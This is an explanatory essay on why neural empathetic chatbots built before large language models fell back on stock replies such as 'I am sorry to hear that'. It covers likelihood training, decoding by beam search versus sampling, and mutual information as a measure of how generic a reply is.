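# Generic sympathetic replies in neural empathetic dialogue systems before large language models

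## How early neural chatbots were trained to reply

Empathetic dialogue systems are chatbots meant to respond to a person's feelings as well as to the content of a message. From about 2018 to 2022, before large language models took over, researchers built them by training neural networks on conversations between people, and the networks came to rely on a small set of sympathetic sentences. *CEM* (Sabour, Zheng and Huang, 2021) gives an example in which a parent says that looking through old photographs of the children brings back the time when they were that size, "a bittersweet feeling, for sure". A chatbot named MoEL replied, "I am sorry to hear that, I am sorry to hear that." In the original conversation, the other person agreed about the feeling and added, "They grow up so fast."

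That apology came from MoEL's training, not from a hand-written rule. Understanding how requires knowing what such a network computes and how a program uses it to generate a sentence.

### A reply as a chain of predictions

Most neural chatbots of the period were sequence-to-sequence models, which are neural networks that read one text and write another, one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. In *A Neural Conversational Model*, Google researchers Vinyals and Le (2015) took the design almost unchanged from machine translation, with the message in place of the foreign sentence and the reply in place of the translation.

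One of their own exchanges will do to follow the steps. The message is "how are you?" and the reply is "i'm good." The network first takes in the message token by token and condenses it into a list of numbers. From those numbers it computes, for every word in its vocabulary (100,000 of them in this case), the probability that the reply begins with that word. Once "i" is in place, it becomes part of the input, and the network computes a fresh set of probabilities for the second position, where "'m" is a strong candidate. Then comes the third position, and so on until a special marker ends the reply. The probability of the whole reply is the product of the steps. With M for the message:

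p(reply | M) = p(i | M) × p('m | M, i) × p(good | M, i 'm) × p(. | M, i 'm good) × p(end | M, i 'm good .)

Likelihood training is what makes these probabilities any use. The network receives a message together with the reply a person really gave, and the training program adjusts the network's parameters so that this human reply becomes more probable. At each position the true earlier tokens go in, whatever the network would have preferred, so a reply of five tokens amounts to five small exercises in guessing what comes next. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, writes the quantity to minimise as

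L = −(1/N) × (sum, over all tokens in all N training texts, of log p(token | everything before it))

The program takes a small random batch of examples, calculates whether to raise or lower each parameter to reduce L, adjusts each one slightly, and repeats. Current language models learn from text in the same way. L doesn't measure whether a reply is kind, true or apt. As Aboulalaâ notes, a high probability therefore means that a reply is typical, not that it is correct.

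Vinyals and Le reported that their model conversed well "despite optimizing the wrong objective function". They called it wrong because the network learns only to predict the next line, whereas people talk to exchange information, usually with some longer-term purpose.

### Getting one reply out of the probabilities

A trained network supplies probabilities, and a separate procedure, called decoding, uses them to produce a reply. The choice of procedure can change the reply. In an invented example, the network responds to "how are you?" by giving "i" a probability of 0.5 as the first token and "fine" 0.3, with the other 0.2 spread over the rest of the vocabulary. After "i" it gives "'m" 0.6, after "i 'm" it gives "good" 0.5, and after "i 'm good" it gives a full stop 0.9. After "fine" it gives a full stop 0.8. The end marker always follows a full stop.

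Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every position and never revises an earlier choice. It yields "i'm good.", whose probability is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.135. Beam search keeps several candidate replies at each step, say two. After the first step it holds "i" and "fine". After the second it holds "i 'm" at 0.30 and "fine." at 0.24. At the third step the best continuation of "i 'm" has a probability of only 0.15, so "fine." ranks first. Greedy decoding had discarded that reply at the first word. Each added token multiplies the probability by a number no greater than one, so beam search without a length correction also tends towards short replies. Sampling draws each token at random in proportion to its probability. Over a hundred tries, it would produce "fine." about 24 times and "i'm good." 13 or 14 times.

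If one stock sentence is even slightly more probable than every other reply, an exact search for the most probable reply returns it every time, while sampling returns it only in proportion to its probability. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends beam search for translation and summarisation, where there is roughly one correct output, and warns that it tends towards generic, repetitive text in open-ended writing.

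Early chatbot builders still used beam search, sometimes with very large beams. In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) kept 200 partial replies at each step. They knew they could sample instead, but thought it better to find the right objective than to "cope with an inadequate one and add noise to it". The evidence against searching for the most probable text later grew stronger. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) showed that beam search produced badly degenerate text even from GPT-2 Large, a strong language model at the time. Unrestricted sampling produced text that was much less probable than human writing, and of lower quality. The usual compromise is to sample from only the more probable tokens. Top-k sampling draws from the k most probable, and nucleus sampling draws from the smallest set whose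 probabilities add up to a chosen share, such as 0.9.

### Films, Twitter and Reddit

Likelihood training needs an enormous number of messages paired with replies, so researchers used whatever sources they could find. Vinyals and Le trained on 62 million sentences from film subtitles. Subtitle files do not mark who is speaking, so Vinyals and Le treated each sentence as a reply to the one before it, even when the same character said both. Later versions of the collection were larger but no cleaner. *A Repository of Conversational Datasets* (2019) counts 441 million lines in the 2018 English release, which make nearly 317 million training examples. Two neighbouring lines may not come from the same scene or even the same show.

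Twitter provided real exchanges in which people were at least answering each other. Li and colleagues trained on 23 million Twitter snippets from the summer of 2012, as well as on subtitles. Reddit provided even more data. In *Towards Empathetic Open-domain Conversation Models* (2018), Rashkin, Smith and colleagues first trained their networks on 1.7 billion Reddit conversations.

A more basic problem, which cleaner data would not have solved, is that a message determines its reply less than a sentence determines its translation. A German sentence has a few good English translations, and they all mean roughly the same thing. *Why Do Neural Dialog Systems Generate Short and Meaningless Replies?* (Wei, Lu and colleagues, 2017) gives the example "What are you going to do?", which someone could answer with "having lunch", "watching movies" or "sleeping". The message doesn't favour any of these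 answers, and often the earlier conversation doesn't either. The training data usually contain only one reply to a given message, but the network has to spread its probability over all the replies people might have given.

Wei and colleagues trained the same kind of network on English-to-German translation and on dialogue. They scored the output with BLEU, which measures, on a scale up to 100, how many short word sequences a text shares with a human reference. Translation scored 27.2 and dialogue 1.84. The translation network had 5.8 million training pairs and the dialogue network 221,000, so the comparison is not quite fair. Still, a very low score is to be expected in dialogue, because a perfectly good reply can have no words in common with the reference. Wei and colleagues considered this wide range of acceptable replies one cause of dull ones.

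### From the first neural chatbots to large language models

*Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020), a Stanford dissertation, traces chatbots back to ELIZA, a 1966 program that searched a message for keywords and turned the user's sentence around by rule. Later systems copied a stored reply from a similar past conversation, and a 2011 attempt treated replying as a form of statistical translation. The appeal of generating new replies was flexibility. In *Recent Advances in Deep Learning Based Dialogue Systems*, Ni, Young and colleagues (2021) note that a system that selects stored replies produces fluent sentences because people wrote them, but it can never go beyond its store. They add that a generative system can, though it tends to be dull.

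Several groups, including Vinyals and Le, published neural conversation models in 2015. Later that year, Li and colleagues reported that these models tended to reply "I don't know" regardless of the message. They proposed the first remedy aimed at this problem, a scoring rule that favours replies tied to the particular message.

Empathy became a goal of its own in 2018. Rashkin and colleagues, at Facebook and the University of Washington, found that networks trained on Reddit conversations could give cold replies. One answered the message "Someone came to my door with a gun the other day" with "I'm not sure if you're joking or not." The researchers released EmpatheticDialogues, a dataset of about 25,000 conversations that crowdworkers held about emotional situations. After further training on this dataset, the same kind of network answered the same message with "Oh no! What did you do?"

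Rashkin and colleagues used "empathy" to mean a conversational skill, "understanding and acknowledging any implied feelings". Sabour and colleagues, who concede that psychology has no widely accepted definition, divide empathy into two parts. The affective part is an emotional reaction to the other person's feeling. The cognitive part is an understanding of what happened, what the person wants, and why it matters to them. If somebody reports a personal record in weightlifting, "You must be proud" responds to the feeling, while "You must have worked really hard" shows some understanding of what the record took. By this standard, MoEL's reply about the photographs gets the feeling half wrong and has no cognitive part, because it would work equally well for an unrelated problem such as a burst pipe.

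Most later systems tried to give the network better information about what the person was feeling. *MoEL* (Lin, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) used a separate decoder, called a "listener", for each of the 32 emotions labelled in EmpatheticDialogues. One component estimates the speaker's emotion, and the listeners contribute to the reply in proportion to that estimate. The emotion it ranked highest was correct 38 percent of the time. That is well above chance for 32 labels, some of them nearly synonyms, but the wrong listener could still often contribute most to the reply. Lin and colleagues showed the effect by choosing the listener themselves. For a message about cheering up a friend's baby who had scraped a knee, the "caring" listener produced "that was really nice of you", and the "sad" one produced "oh no, i am so sorry to hear that". The wrong listener may also have contributed most in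 the photographs example, though Sabour and colleagues did not report the weights.

*EmpDG* (2019) added a second network to judge whether replies were empathetic and fitted the conversation. In one of its examples, a plain network without any of these additions answers news of a promotion with "I am sorry to hear that." In *MIME* (2020), Majumder, Hong and colleagues had their system partly mirror the speaker's emotion. To do this, they sorted the 32 emotions by intuition into 13 positive and 19 negative ones, with "nostalgic" and "sentimental" among the negative. Sabour and colleagues used a commonsense model to infer what a speaker wants or intends, and their system replied to the example about the photographs with "Yeah, it is always nice to have those memories." *Emp-RFT* (2022), one of the later systems, follows how feelings and topics shift from one turn to the next, and its examples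 still include MoEL and MIME expressing regret where none was called for. Despite their additions, MoEL, MIME and Sabour and colleagues' system all still relied mainly on likelihood training on the human replies.

Large language models then made most of these specialized techniques unnecessary. *ER-EDF* (2026), a project on spoken empathetic dialogue, obtains reference replies by prompting a model in ordinary English. The instructions specify one or two natural sentences and include the line "Acknowledge feelings briefly and keep the dialogue moving".

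Present assistants are also trained with reinforcement learning from ratings, which the systems above mostly did not use. The model writes replies, and each gets a score, called the reward, from a person or from a second model that has learned to predict people's judgments or applies written criteria. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters to make highly scored replies more probable. Formally, it maximises the average reward over replies sampled from the model, usually with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Unlike likelihood training, which credits only the reply a person actually gave, this method can reward a reply that nobody has ever given. *Teaching Machines to Converse* already used reinforcement learning to keep conversations going well over many turns, and Majumder and colleagues mention a 2020 system that used it to improve how the user felt about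 the reply. Each score is normally based on one reply, or a few replies to the same message, so it does not directly measure how often the same sentence appears in other conversations.

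## What makes a reply generic

Sabour and colleagues call replies such as MoEL's "I am sorry to hear that" generic because these replies need not depend on the user's situation, reveal little about it, and fit many other situations. Li and colleagues expressed the same idea mathematically in 2015, when they tried to avoid replies that "unconditionally enjoy high probability".

### Two probabilities

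Let S be a message and T a reply. Then p(T|S) is the probability that the system answers S with T, and p(T) is the probability of T when the message could be anything. To get p(T), take p(T|S) for every message, weight it by how often that message comes in, and add up the results:

p(T) = sum, over all messages S, of p(S) × p(T|S)

A generic reply has a high p(T), and its p(T|S) stays close to that figure for most messages. Li and colleagues compare the two on a logarithmic scale:

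log p(T|S) − log p(T)

Statisticians call this difference pointwise mutual information. With base-2 logarithms, it is measured in bits, and each bit represents a factor of two.

In an invented example, a user writes that their dog has died. The chatbot answers "I'm sorry to hear that" with probability 0.30, and it gives that reply with probability 0.25 over all messages. The ratio is 1.2, so the pointwise mutual information, which is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio, is about 0.26 bits. "Was she ill for long?" has a probability of only 0.02 after this message but 0.0001 over all messages, which gives a ratio of 200, or 7.6 bits. The apology is fifteen times as likely as the question, but it gives almost no information about the message. The value is negative when a reply is less likely than usual. For example, if the chatbot apologises after news of a promotion with probability 0.05, the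 value is −2.3 bits.

By Bayes' rule, log p(S|T) − log p(S) gives the same number. So the measure also shows how much a reply helps someone guess the message if they know how the chatbot tends to respond but see only the reply. "Was she ill for long?" makes the message about the dog 200 times as probable as before, while the apology makes it 1.2 times as probable.

A high p(T) limits how much information a reply can carry. No probability exceeds 1, so the difference cannot exceed −log p(T), and a sentence that makes up a quarter of all replies carries at most 2 bits, however apt it is. But carrying few bits does not make a reply generic unless it is also common. A sentence that the chatbot produces once in a billion replies, whatever the message, carries zero bits but is too rare to count as generic.

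### The average and its ceiling

To describe a whole chatbot, one averages the pointwise figure over all pairs of message and reply, weighting each pair by how often it occurs. The result is mutual information. Zhang, Galley and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Informative and Diverse Conversational Responses via Adversarial Information Maximization*, write it as

I(S;T) = H(T) − H(T|S)

H stands for entropy. H(T) is minus the sum, over all replies, of p(T) × log p(T), and it measures how unpredictable the reply T is to somebody who has not seen the message S. H(T|S) measures how unpredictable the reply still is after they have seen it.

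Greedy decoding and beam search normally give the same reply every time they get the same message. In that case H(T|S) is zero, and the mutual information equals H(T), the entropy of the replies. The entropy of N different replies is at most log N, reached only when all N are equally common. The number of different replies a system gives therefore limits how much information they can carry about the messages.

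The simplest case is a thought experiment in *A Comparative Multidimensional Analysis of Empathetic Systems* (Lee, Kummerfeld and colleagues, 2024), in which a program detects whether a message is happy or sad and answers "I'm happy to hear that" or "I'm sorry to hear that". Its replies convey 1 bit if the two are equally common and less otherwise. If 80 percent are the sad reply, they convey 0.72 bits. A program with one stock reply for each of the 32 emotion labels in EmpatheticDialogues can convey up to 5 bits, since 32 = 2⁵. Rewording does not raise the limit, because picking at random among a hundred phrasings for each label raises H(T) and H(T|S) by the same amount.

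Lee and colleagues ran published systems on 5,255 prompts from EmpatheticDialogues. If the prompts are all different and equally likely, it takes 12.4 bits to identify one of them. A player of the guessing game who learned only the emotion label would still have about 164 prompts to choose from, even if the labels were evenly spread. Knowing only whether the emotion was happy or sad would leave more than 2,600. MoEL gave 984 different replies, while the human listeners in the dataset gave 5,201. MoEL's replies can therefore carry at most 9.9 bits about the prompt, and fewer if it used some replies much more often than others. The 5-bit limit does not apply to MoEL because its decoders also receive the words of the message.

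These figures all describe a policy, the complete rule that gives the probability of each reply to each message. They can't be calculated from a single exchange, because p(T) depends on what the system would have written in reply to other messages. For example, one chatbot might write "I'm sorry to hear that" only to people with burst pipes, while another might write it to everybody. Someone with a burst pipe would get the same reply from both, but only the first chatbot's reply would show what the message was about.

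### Short, safe, polite and other near relations

Complaints about generic replies are often mixed with other complaints, of which length is the easiest to separate. In *What makes a good conversation?* (See et al., 2019), a chatbot answers "Yes, I'm studying law at the moment" with "That sounds like a lot of fun!" At one setting, a version with a control for specificity instead produced "So you are a law student?", which is shorter but suits far fewer messages. A long text can also be generic, like a page-long horoscope that fits almost anyone.

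A reply can be safe, meaning unlikely to upset or offend, without being generic. See and colleagues suggest answering "My grandfather died last month" with "I'm so sorry. Were you close to your grandfather?", which is both safe and specific. "It was God's will" would fit nearly any death, but it is far from safe, and bereaved parents interviewed for *Consoling the Bereaved* called it unhelpful.

Generic replies need not be polite. Li and colleagues gave a network trained on film subtitles the message "What are you doing?" and classed all of its top-ranked replies as generic, including "Get out of the way". A polite reply can also be specific. Cambridge Dictionary's *i was so sorry to hear* (2017), a blog post on phrases of sympathy, offers "your loss" and "the sad news about your sister" as endings for the same polite opening, and only the second identifies who the news was about.

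How often a system repeats itself doesn't determine how generic its replies are. Zhang and colleagues point out that a system can rotate through "I don't know", "I haven't a clue", "I haven't the foggiest" and "I couldn't tell you" without being any more informative. A railway clerk who says "platform four" two hundred times a day, always to people asking for the same train, is informative every time. Zhang and colleagues also describe a system that always says "I like music" and never "I like jazz", which is meant to show that replies can be informative without being diverse. Taken literally, this example contradicts their own formula, since a system with only one reply has an entropy of zero and conveys no information. The example works if the system says "I like music" only in reply to questions about taste.

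These probabilities don't measure sincerity, which depends on what the speaker feels. An old family friend may say only "I'm so sorry" and mean it, while a salesman can fake delight at the particular roses in a customer's garden.

A generic reply is not necessarily wrong. Khayrallah and Sedoc (2020), in *Measuring the 'I don't know' Problem through the Lens of Gricean Quantity*, use the philosopher Grice's 1975 maxims of conversation to sort bad answers to "What color is grass?" "Grass is purple" is false, "I like pizza" is irrelevant and "is green grass usually" is garbled. "I don't know" breaks the maxim of quantity, under which speakers should be informative. The false and garbled answers are the least generic of the four, since a reader could make a fair guess at the question from either. "I don't know" can be a good answer from somebody who doesn't know, and Khayrallah and Sedoc count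 it as a failure only when the system could have done better. Their test compares the model's score for "I don't know" with its score for the reply a person actually gave. The test can therefore detect a preference for one stock sentence chosen in advance, but it doesn't measure how much an arbitrary reply reveals about the question.

### "I'm sorry for your loss"

How generic a reply is depends on which messages go into p(T). Suppose that one message in 64 reports a death, and that a chatbot says "I'm sorry for your loss" in reply to all of those and to nothing else. Over all messages, the sentence carries 6 bits, because it reveals that somebody has died. Among messages from bereaved people it carries none, because the chatbot says it whether they lost a parent or a colleague, and whether the death was sudden or followed a long illness. A mutual information figure therefore means little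 unless the reader knows which messages it covers.

A generic condolence is often the right thing to say. A 2023 column in Daily Maverick, a South African news outlet, calls "sorry" perfectly appropriate and tells readers, "Don't say nothing." Yahya's *A Study of Condolences in Iraqi Arabic with Reference to English* quotes the linguist Ferguson's definition of politeness formulas as ritual exchanges "without much in the way of referential meaning" but with considerable importance in personal interaction. This definition seems to fit condolences, which acknowledge the death and offer sympathy to a mourner who already knows what happened.

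Bereaved people complain about stock remarks. *Support needs, support use and perceived helpfulness of support*, a survey that followed people bereaved during the COVID-19 pandemic, reports that friends and relatives used unhelpful platitudes to comfort and reassure them. The parents in *Consoling the Bereaved* objected to "You can have another baby" and "God wanted another angel". Those two remarks explain the death or play it down, which a plain "sorry" does not, so they seem to be evidence against a kind of consolation more than against stock wording itself. People in both studies also found it unhelpful when others avoided the subject.

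### A quotation for every message

The opposite case is a chatbot with a fixed table that assigns each of the 5,255 prompts a different quotation, chosen at random from a large dictionary. The chatbot is useless because the quotations are chosen without regard to the prompts, so a person whose cat is ill may receive a line about whaling. Yet each quotation identifies its prompt, so if the prompts are equally likely, the mutual information is 12.4 bits, the maximum possible.

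In his introduction to Claude Shannon's theory of communication, Warren Weaver warned that "information must not be confused with meaning", and noted that a meaningful message and pure nonsense can carry equal amounts of information (*Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver's Introduction*). This is awkward for Zhang and colleagues, who propose mutual information as the measure of whether replies are relevant and fully address the message. It also limits Khayrallah and Sedoc's argument that scoring replies by how well they predict the message, as Li and colleagues did, is a way to improve relevance rather than diversity. Their argument is plausible when the predictor has learned from human conversations, as it had in that case. A chatbot could instead use a table that pairs each message with a different quotation about whaling. People don't answer news of a sick cat with whaling, so the quotation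 would not help a predictor trained on human conversations recover the message. But if the probabilities come from the chatbot's own table, every quotation predicts its message perfectly, whether or not it is relevant.

Real systems have gone partway in this direction. See and colleagues measured specificity by how rare a reply's words were, regardless of the message, and adjusted their chatbot to favour rare words. With a strong preference for them, it answered the law student, "I majored in practising my spiritual full time philosophy test." With a stronger one, it produced a string of fragments from several languages. They also tried favouring words related to the message. Asked "Do you go get coffee often", the chatbot then gave a reply that was on topic but not sensible: "Not often, usually with drinks, espresso, latte, tea, etc."

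### Formula and template

Replies can also be specific in content yet all follow the same plan. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) includes a reply that the language model GPT-4 Turbo wrote to someone who flew into rages over a video game. It starts, "I'm really sorry to hear that you're experiencing this intense rage", then calls the person's passion for the game understandable and gives advice, including time limits and breathing exercises. A player of the guessing game would easily identify the message it answers, so the reply is not generic. But if the model also answers messages about a divorce or a failed exam with an apology, a paraphrase, reassurance and a list of suggestions, its replies still share a uniform structure.

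Mutual information can pick this out if one applies it to the order of moves as well as to the words. Let F be the sequence of moves in a reply. Since the words determine the moves, the total divides in two:

I(S;T) = I(S;F) + I(S;T|F)

The first term is the information the sequence of moves gives about the message, and the second is what the wording adds once the sequence is known. If a chatbot always follows the same sequence, the first term is zero and all the information is in the wording. If it sends everybody "I'm sorry to hear that", both terms are zero.

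A sympathy formula is a stock sentence of sympathy or approval with more or less fixed wording, while a sympathy template is a recurring order of moves whose wording changes with the message. Gueorguieva and colleagues divide sympathetic language into ten kinds of move, which they call "tactics", label the stretches of each reply by tactic, and search the resulting sequences for patterns. "I'm so sorry to hear that" is their example of one tactic, emotional expression. The pattern they found begins with an optional emotional expression, followed by paraphrase and validation in either order, sometimes repeated several times. Advice, information and more paraphrase come next, sometimes after another emotional expression or some encouragement.

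A formula can therefore fill the first place in a template, although most of the information comes from the paraphrase after it. Because the emotional expression is optional, a model could also drop the formula and still follow the template. Gueorguieva and colleagues say that the replies often refer back to what the person wrote, so they vary with context, unlike "an automated voicemail message". They suggest that people may not notice the predictable cadence the first few times but may notice it after several conversations.

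## Why likelihood training produced "I don't know"

In the film subtitles that Li and colleagues used for training, 0.45 percent of sentences contain "I don't know", which they call a high rate for such a varied collection. When the trained network replied to lines from film scripts, four replies made up 32 percent of the total: "I don't know what you are talking about", "I don't know", "Oh my god" and "I don't think that is a good idea".

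The 0.45 percent and 32 percent figures count different things, so their ratio of about 70 doesn't measure how much the network exaggerated the habit. The 0.45 percent covers every training sentence that contains the phrase, including ones like "I don't know where he parked." The 32 percent covers only complete replies that match one of four strings, two of which don't contain the phrase. A direct comparison would require the share of training replies that exactly match one of the four strings. The two strings that contain the phrase can't account for more than 0.45 percent of the training sentences, and it is hard to believe that the other two make up anything close to the remaining 31 percent or so. The network therefore produced these replies more often than they appeared in the training data, but these figures don't show how much more often.

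Li and colleagues also list some of the network's candidate replies to "How old are you?", with their scores:

| Candidate reply | Average log-probability per token |
|---|---|
| I don't know. | −0.79 |
| I'm fine. | −1.06 |
| I'm all right. | −1.17 |
| I'm not sure. | −1.17 |
| Twenty-five. | −1.64 |
| Five. | −1.66 |
| Eight. | −1.71 |

The first four replies scored highest. The researchers picked the three ages by hand from further down the list. The score is an average over tokens, so it doesn't show how probable each whole reply was. Suppose the logarithms are natural, "I don't know." takes six tokens (with "don't" split in two, plus the full stop and the end marker) and each age takes three. Then "I don't know." has a probability of roughly 0.9 percent and "Twenty-five." roughly 0.7 percent. The three ages together come to 2 percent, and there are dozens of other ages. So the network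 may well have given far more probability to ages as a group than to "I don't know", even though no single age came first.

### From 10 percent to 100 percent

Suppose that 1,000 people answer the same message. One hundred of them say "I don't know", and the other 900 each say something different. A network that has learned this perfectly assigns "I don't know" a probability of 0.1 and each of the other replies 0.001. If the program samples from these probabilities, it outputs "I don't know" one time in ten, as people do. If it picks the most probable reply, it outputs "I don't know" every time, even though the network's probabilities are correct. The same would happen if only two people had said "I don't know" and the other 998 had each said something different.

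Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, calculate how rare a repeated output can be and still be the most probable one. They assume N equally likely good texts, and a fraction ε of training examples in which one of ten bad texts has replaced the good one. Each good text then has probability (1 − ε)/N and each bad one ε/10. For a simple sentence with 20 correct translations, a good text is the most probable as long as ε is below one third. For a scientific paper with 2¹⁰⁰ possible abstracts, ε has to be below 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰. If one abstract in a trillion were bad, a network that learned this distribution perfectly would rank a bad text first, yet sampling from it would produce a bad text only once in a trillion tries. The same arithmetic applies to "I don't know", even though it is a legitimate reply and not noise.

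To become the most likely response to thousands of messages rather than just one, a reply must also suit most of them. *Improving Neural Conversational Models with Entropy-Based Data Filtering* (2019) calls the fact that one message can have many replies the one-to-many problem, and the fact that one reply can suit many messages the many-to-one problem. After a message about lost keys, replies about keys split the probability among themselves, and replies about the weekend do the same after a message about the weekend. "I don't know" is a possible reply to both messages, in the same words each time.

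### What the loss rewards

Li and colleagues blamed generic output on an objective that favours replies that are probable given the message, p(T|S), but ignores how probable the message is given the reply. "Objective" here can mean either the loss that training minimises or the rule that picks a reply afterwards.

As an account of training, the explanation meets a serious objection. Let p be the probabilities with which people reply and q the network's. For a given message, the average loss is

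−(sum, over all replies T, of p(T|S) × log q(T|S)) = H(p) + D(p, q)

H(p) is the entropy of people's replies, which the network can't change. D(p, q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. The loss is therefore lowest when the network reproduces the human distribution exactly, including how often people say "I don't know". In the example of the 1,000 people, a network that does this has a loss of 9.30 bits. A network that raises "I don't know" to 50 percent and divides the rest evenly among the other replies has a loss of 9.83 bits. A network that only says "I don't know" gives zero probability to 900 real replies, so its loss is infinite. Likelihood training thus penalises a network for giving a common reply more often than people do, which training on a reward does not do by itself.

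The explanation fits how the program picks a reply better than how it is trained. Li and colleagues trained their network by likelihood as usual, rather than on a two-way objective, and changed only the score for choosing a reply. This change alone made the replies more varied. Better candidates were already available, but the program did not select them under the usual rule.

Likelihood training is still partly responsible, because it doesn't reward a reply for being specific. If film characters answer 10 percent of questions with "I don't know", a network that fits the data perfectly will do the same, even where it could have given a better answer. But the loss alone can't explain why a network would say it more often than people do.

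### Too many good answers

The more replies a message allows, the smaller each one's share of the probability, and the more easily a stock reply can rank highest. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2018) try to derive this formally in *Why Do Neural Response Generation Models Prefer Universal Replies?* Their example is the message "I would add Metropolis to the list." Some people replied that they loved the film, one praised the director, and another asked whether it was based on a book.

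Wu and colleagues split the probability of a reply into two factors: the probability of its set of words given the message, and the probability of their order given the words and the message. They find that if a message has K different correct replies, the first factor is limited to about 1/K, and the model scores best in training by favouring the words most frequent across those replies over less common ones such as "background" and "director". The second factor, after some approximations, depends mainly on grammar and hardly at all on the message.

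The 1/K limit is sound, since the probabilities of K equally common replies can't average more than 1/K. The rest of the derivation is less convincing because it treats the words of a reply as independent given the message, whereas a sequence-to-sequence network predicts each word from the words before it. It also assumes from the start that the training data contain universal replies, each of which answers an enormous number of messages.

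Wei and colleagues tested the idea by making translation more like conversation. They shuffled the German sentences among some of their English–German training pairs, so that an English sentence no longer determined the German sentence paired with it. They kept the network and its settings the same and decoded with a beam of 12. They measured the length of the output and the entropy of its individual words, which falls when a system relies on a smaller set of words.

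| System | Length, as % of human text | Entropy of words |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | 81.3 | 7.92 |
| Translation, no shuffling | 98.9 | 9.98 |
| Translation, 25% shuffled | 97.9 | 9.81 |
| Translation, 50% shuffled | 96.6 | 9.66 |
| Translation, 75% shuffled | 92.6 | 9.39 |
| Translation, 100% shuffled | 74.0 | 4.46 |

Shuffling made the translations shorter and their words more common, as in dialogue. Quality declined surprisingly slowly. With three quarters of the pairs shuffled, the network still translated tolerably, with a BLEU score of 17.2 against 27.2 for the intact data. Amplification probably helped, since a correct translation with a modest share of the probability can still be more probable than any of the millions of wrong sentences that divide the rest. Translation collapsed only when every pair was shuffled and nothing connected the two sides. The network could then learn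 only how common each German sentence is, and a search will tend to return the same few common sentences whatever the input. Full shuffling therefore imitates a message that has no bearing on the reply, which is different from a message with many good replies. Judging by length, dialogue falls somewhere between 75 and 100 percent shuffled.

A cleaner comparison uses the same network for requests that vary in how open they are. Yoshida and colleagues ran an exact search, which is guaranteed to find the most probable output, on LLaMA-7B, a 2023 language model that was not trained to follow instructions. For 70.7 percent of 1,000 instructions, the most probable response was empty. Most of the exceptions were factual questions with a single answer. They found a related pattern in a Chinese–English translation network. For longer sentences, the empty output had a lower probability, yet it was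 more often the most probable output. The probability of each full translation had evidently fallen even faster, because a long sentence has so many possible translations.

### Searching harder

If picking the most probable reply makes replies dull, a more thorough search should make them duller. Li and colleagues compared greedy decoding with a beam search of width 200 on Twitter data. Greedy decoding scored 0.148 and beam search 0.107 on distinct-2, the number of different two-word sequences in the replies divided by the total number of words. Human judges in *Importance of Search and Evaluation Strategies in Neural Dialogue Modeling* (2018) rated greedy decoding well below beam search, so less varied replies weren't necessarily worse.

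Greedy decoding also looks for probable text, so sampling is a better comparison. The most careful work on this comes from translation. In *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018) replaced every occurrence of ten words in the training translations with one of two substitutes, in proportions they controlled, and then trained a new network. Sampling from the network closely reproduced those proportions at every setting, while beam search overused whichever substitute was more common. The experiment reproduces the example of the 1,000 people in a real network, using single words.

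In *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation*, Müller and Sennrich (2021) similarly replaced some of the training translations with untranslated copies of the source sentence. When about 10 percent of the training examples were copies, around 50 percent of beam search outputs were copies. When they instead drew 100 samples from the network for each sentence and kept the one most similar to the others, copies fell below 10 percent, so the network itself had not learned to copy half the time.

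Beam search may partly explain why the figure is 50 percent and not 100. Ott and colleagues found that a copy begins with a very improbable word, but that after about three words the network is almost certain to continue copying. Beam search finds the copy only if it keeps that first word, which wider beams do more often. In a French system whose training data contained between 1 and 2 percent copies, the share of copies in the output rose from 2.6 percent with a single candidate to 3.5 percent with 20. By contrast, Khayrallah and Sedoc found that the score of "I don't know" is relatively high from the first token, so even a narrow search can find it.

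Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, make the general case that the fault lies in the search for the most probable output. They compared human translations with samples and with beam search output for three language pairs in both directions. The samples matched the lengths, word frequencies and word order of the human text fairly well, while beam search output was usually less similar and shorter. They argue that the most probable translation often has so little probability that choosing it is almost arbitrary. Search errors can hide this problem. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (2019) reports that beam search missed the most probable translation for more than half of the sentences, and that this often helped because that translation was frequently the empty string.

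These studies establish the mechanism but don't show how much of the 32 percent it explains in dialogue. Measuring that would require sampling from a network like Li and colleagues' and counting how often the four strings appear.

### Replies that begin with "I"

In *Improving Neural Response Diversity with Frequency-Aware Cross-Entropy Loss*, Jiang, Ren and colleagues (2019) found that 14 percent of replies in their training data began with "i", compared with 74 percent of the network's replies to one set of messages and 72 percent to another. The words "'m" and "not", which tend to follow "i", each rose from 1 percent of all tokens to 5 percent. Jiang and colleagues argue that once a reply has begun with "i", few continuations remain likely, and many of those are generic.

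They trace this to the loss function. Each occurrence of a token in the training data adds to the total loss, so frequent tokens contribute far more than rare ones, and training favours them. They call this loss imbalance and designed a reweighted loss to correct it.

The imbalance exists, but a frequent token also has to give way whenever another token is correct. Let q be the probability that the network gives to "i" in first position. A training reply that opens with "i" pushes the token's score up by an amount proportional to 1 − q. A reply that opens with anything else pushes it down in proportion to q. With "i" correct 14 percent of the time, the pushes balance when

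0.14 × (1 − q) = 0.86 × q

which gives q = 0.14. A network that gave "i" 72 percent would face strong pressure to lower it.

The greedy decoding that Jiang and colleagues used for their baseline could instead explain the gap. Suppose that "i" is the most probable opening word after 72 percent of messages, with a probability of 17 percent, and that its probability is 6 percent after the rest. Its average probability is then 14 percent, as in the training data, but greedy decoding begins 72 percent of the replies with "i". Because their counts come from finished replies, we can't tell from them whether this happened or the network overestimated "i". The average probability of "i" before decoding would show which explanation is correct.

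A weaker version of their explanation could still be true. Frequent tokens give a network more training examples, so one that is too small or stops training early may learn them first and learn rarer tokens badly. But Jiang and colleagues also mention that the network with the lowest training loss usually had very low diversity, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that too little training was the main cause.

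### What an imperfect fit adds

Decoding can't fully explain the generic replies, because "I'm fine" ranked second among the replies to "How old are you?" People hardly ever answer that question that way. Either the network failed to distinguish the question from "How are you?", or it learned only a weak link between questions and answers because neighbouring lines in the subtitle data may belong to different scenes.

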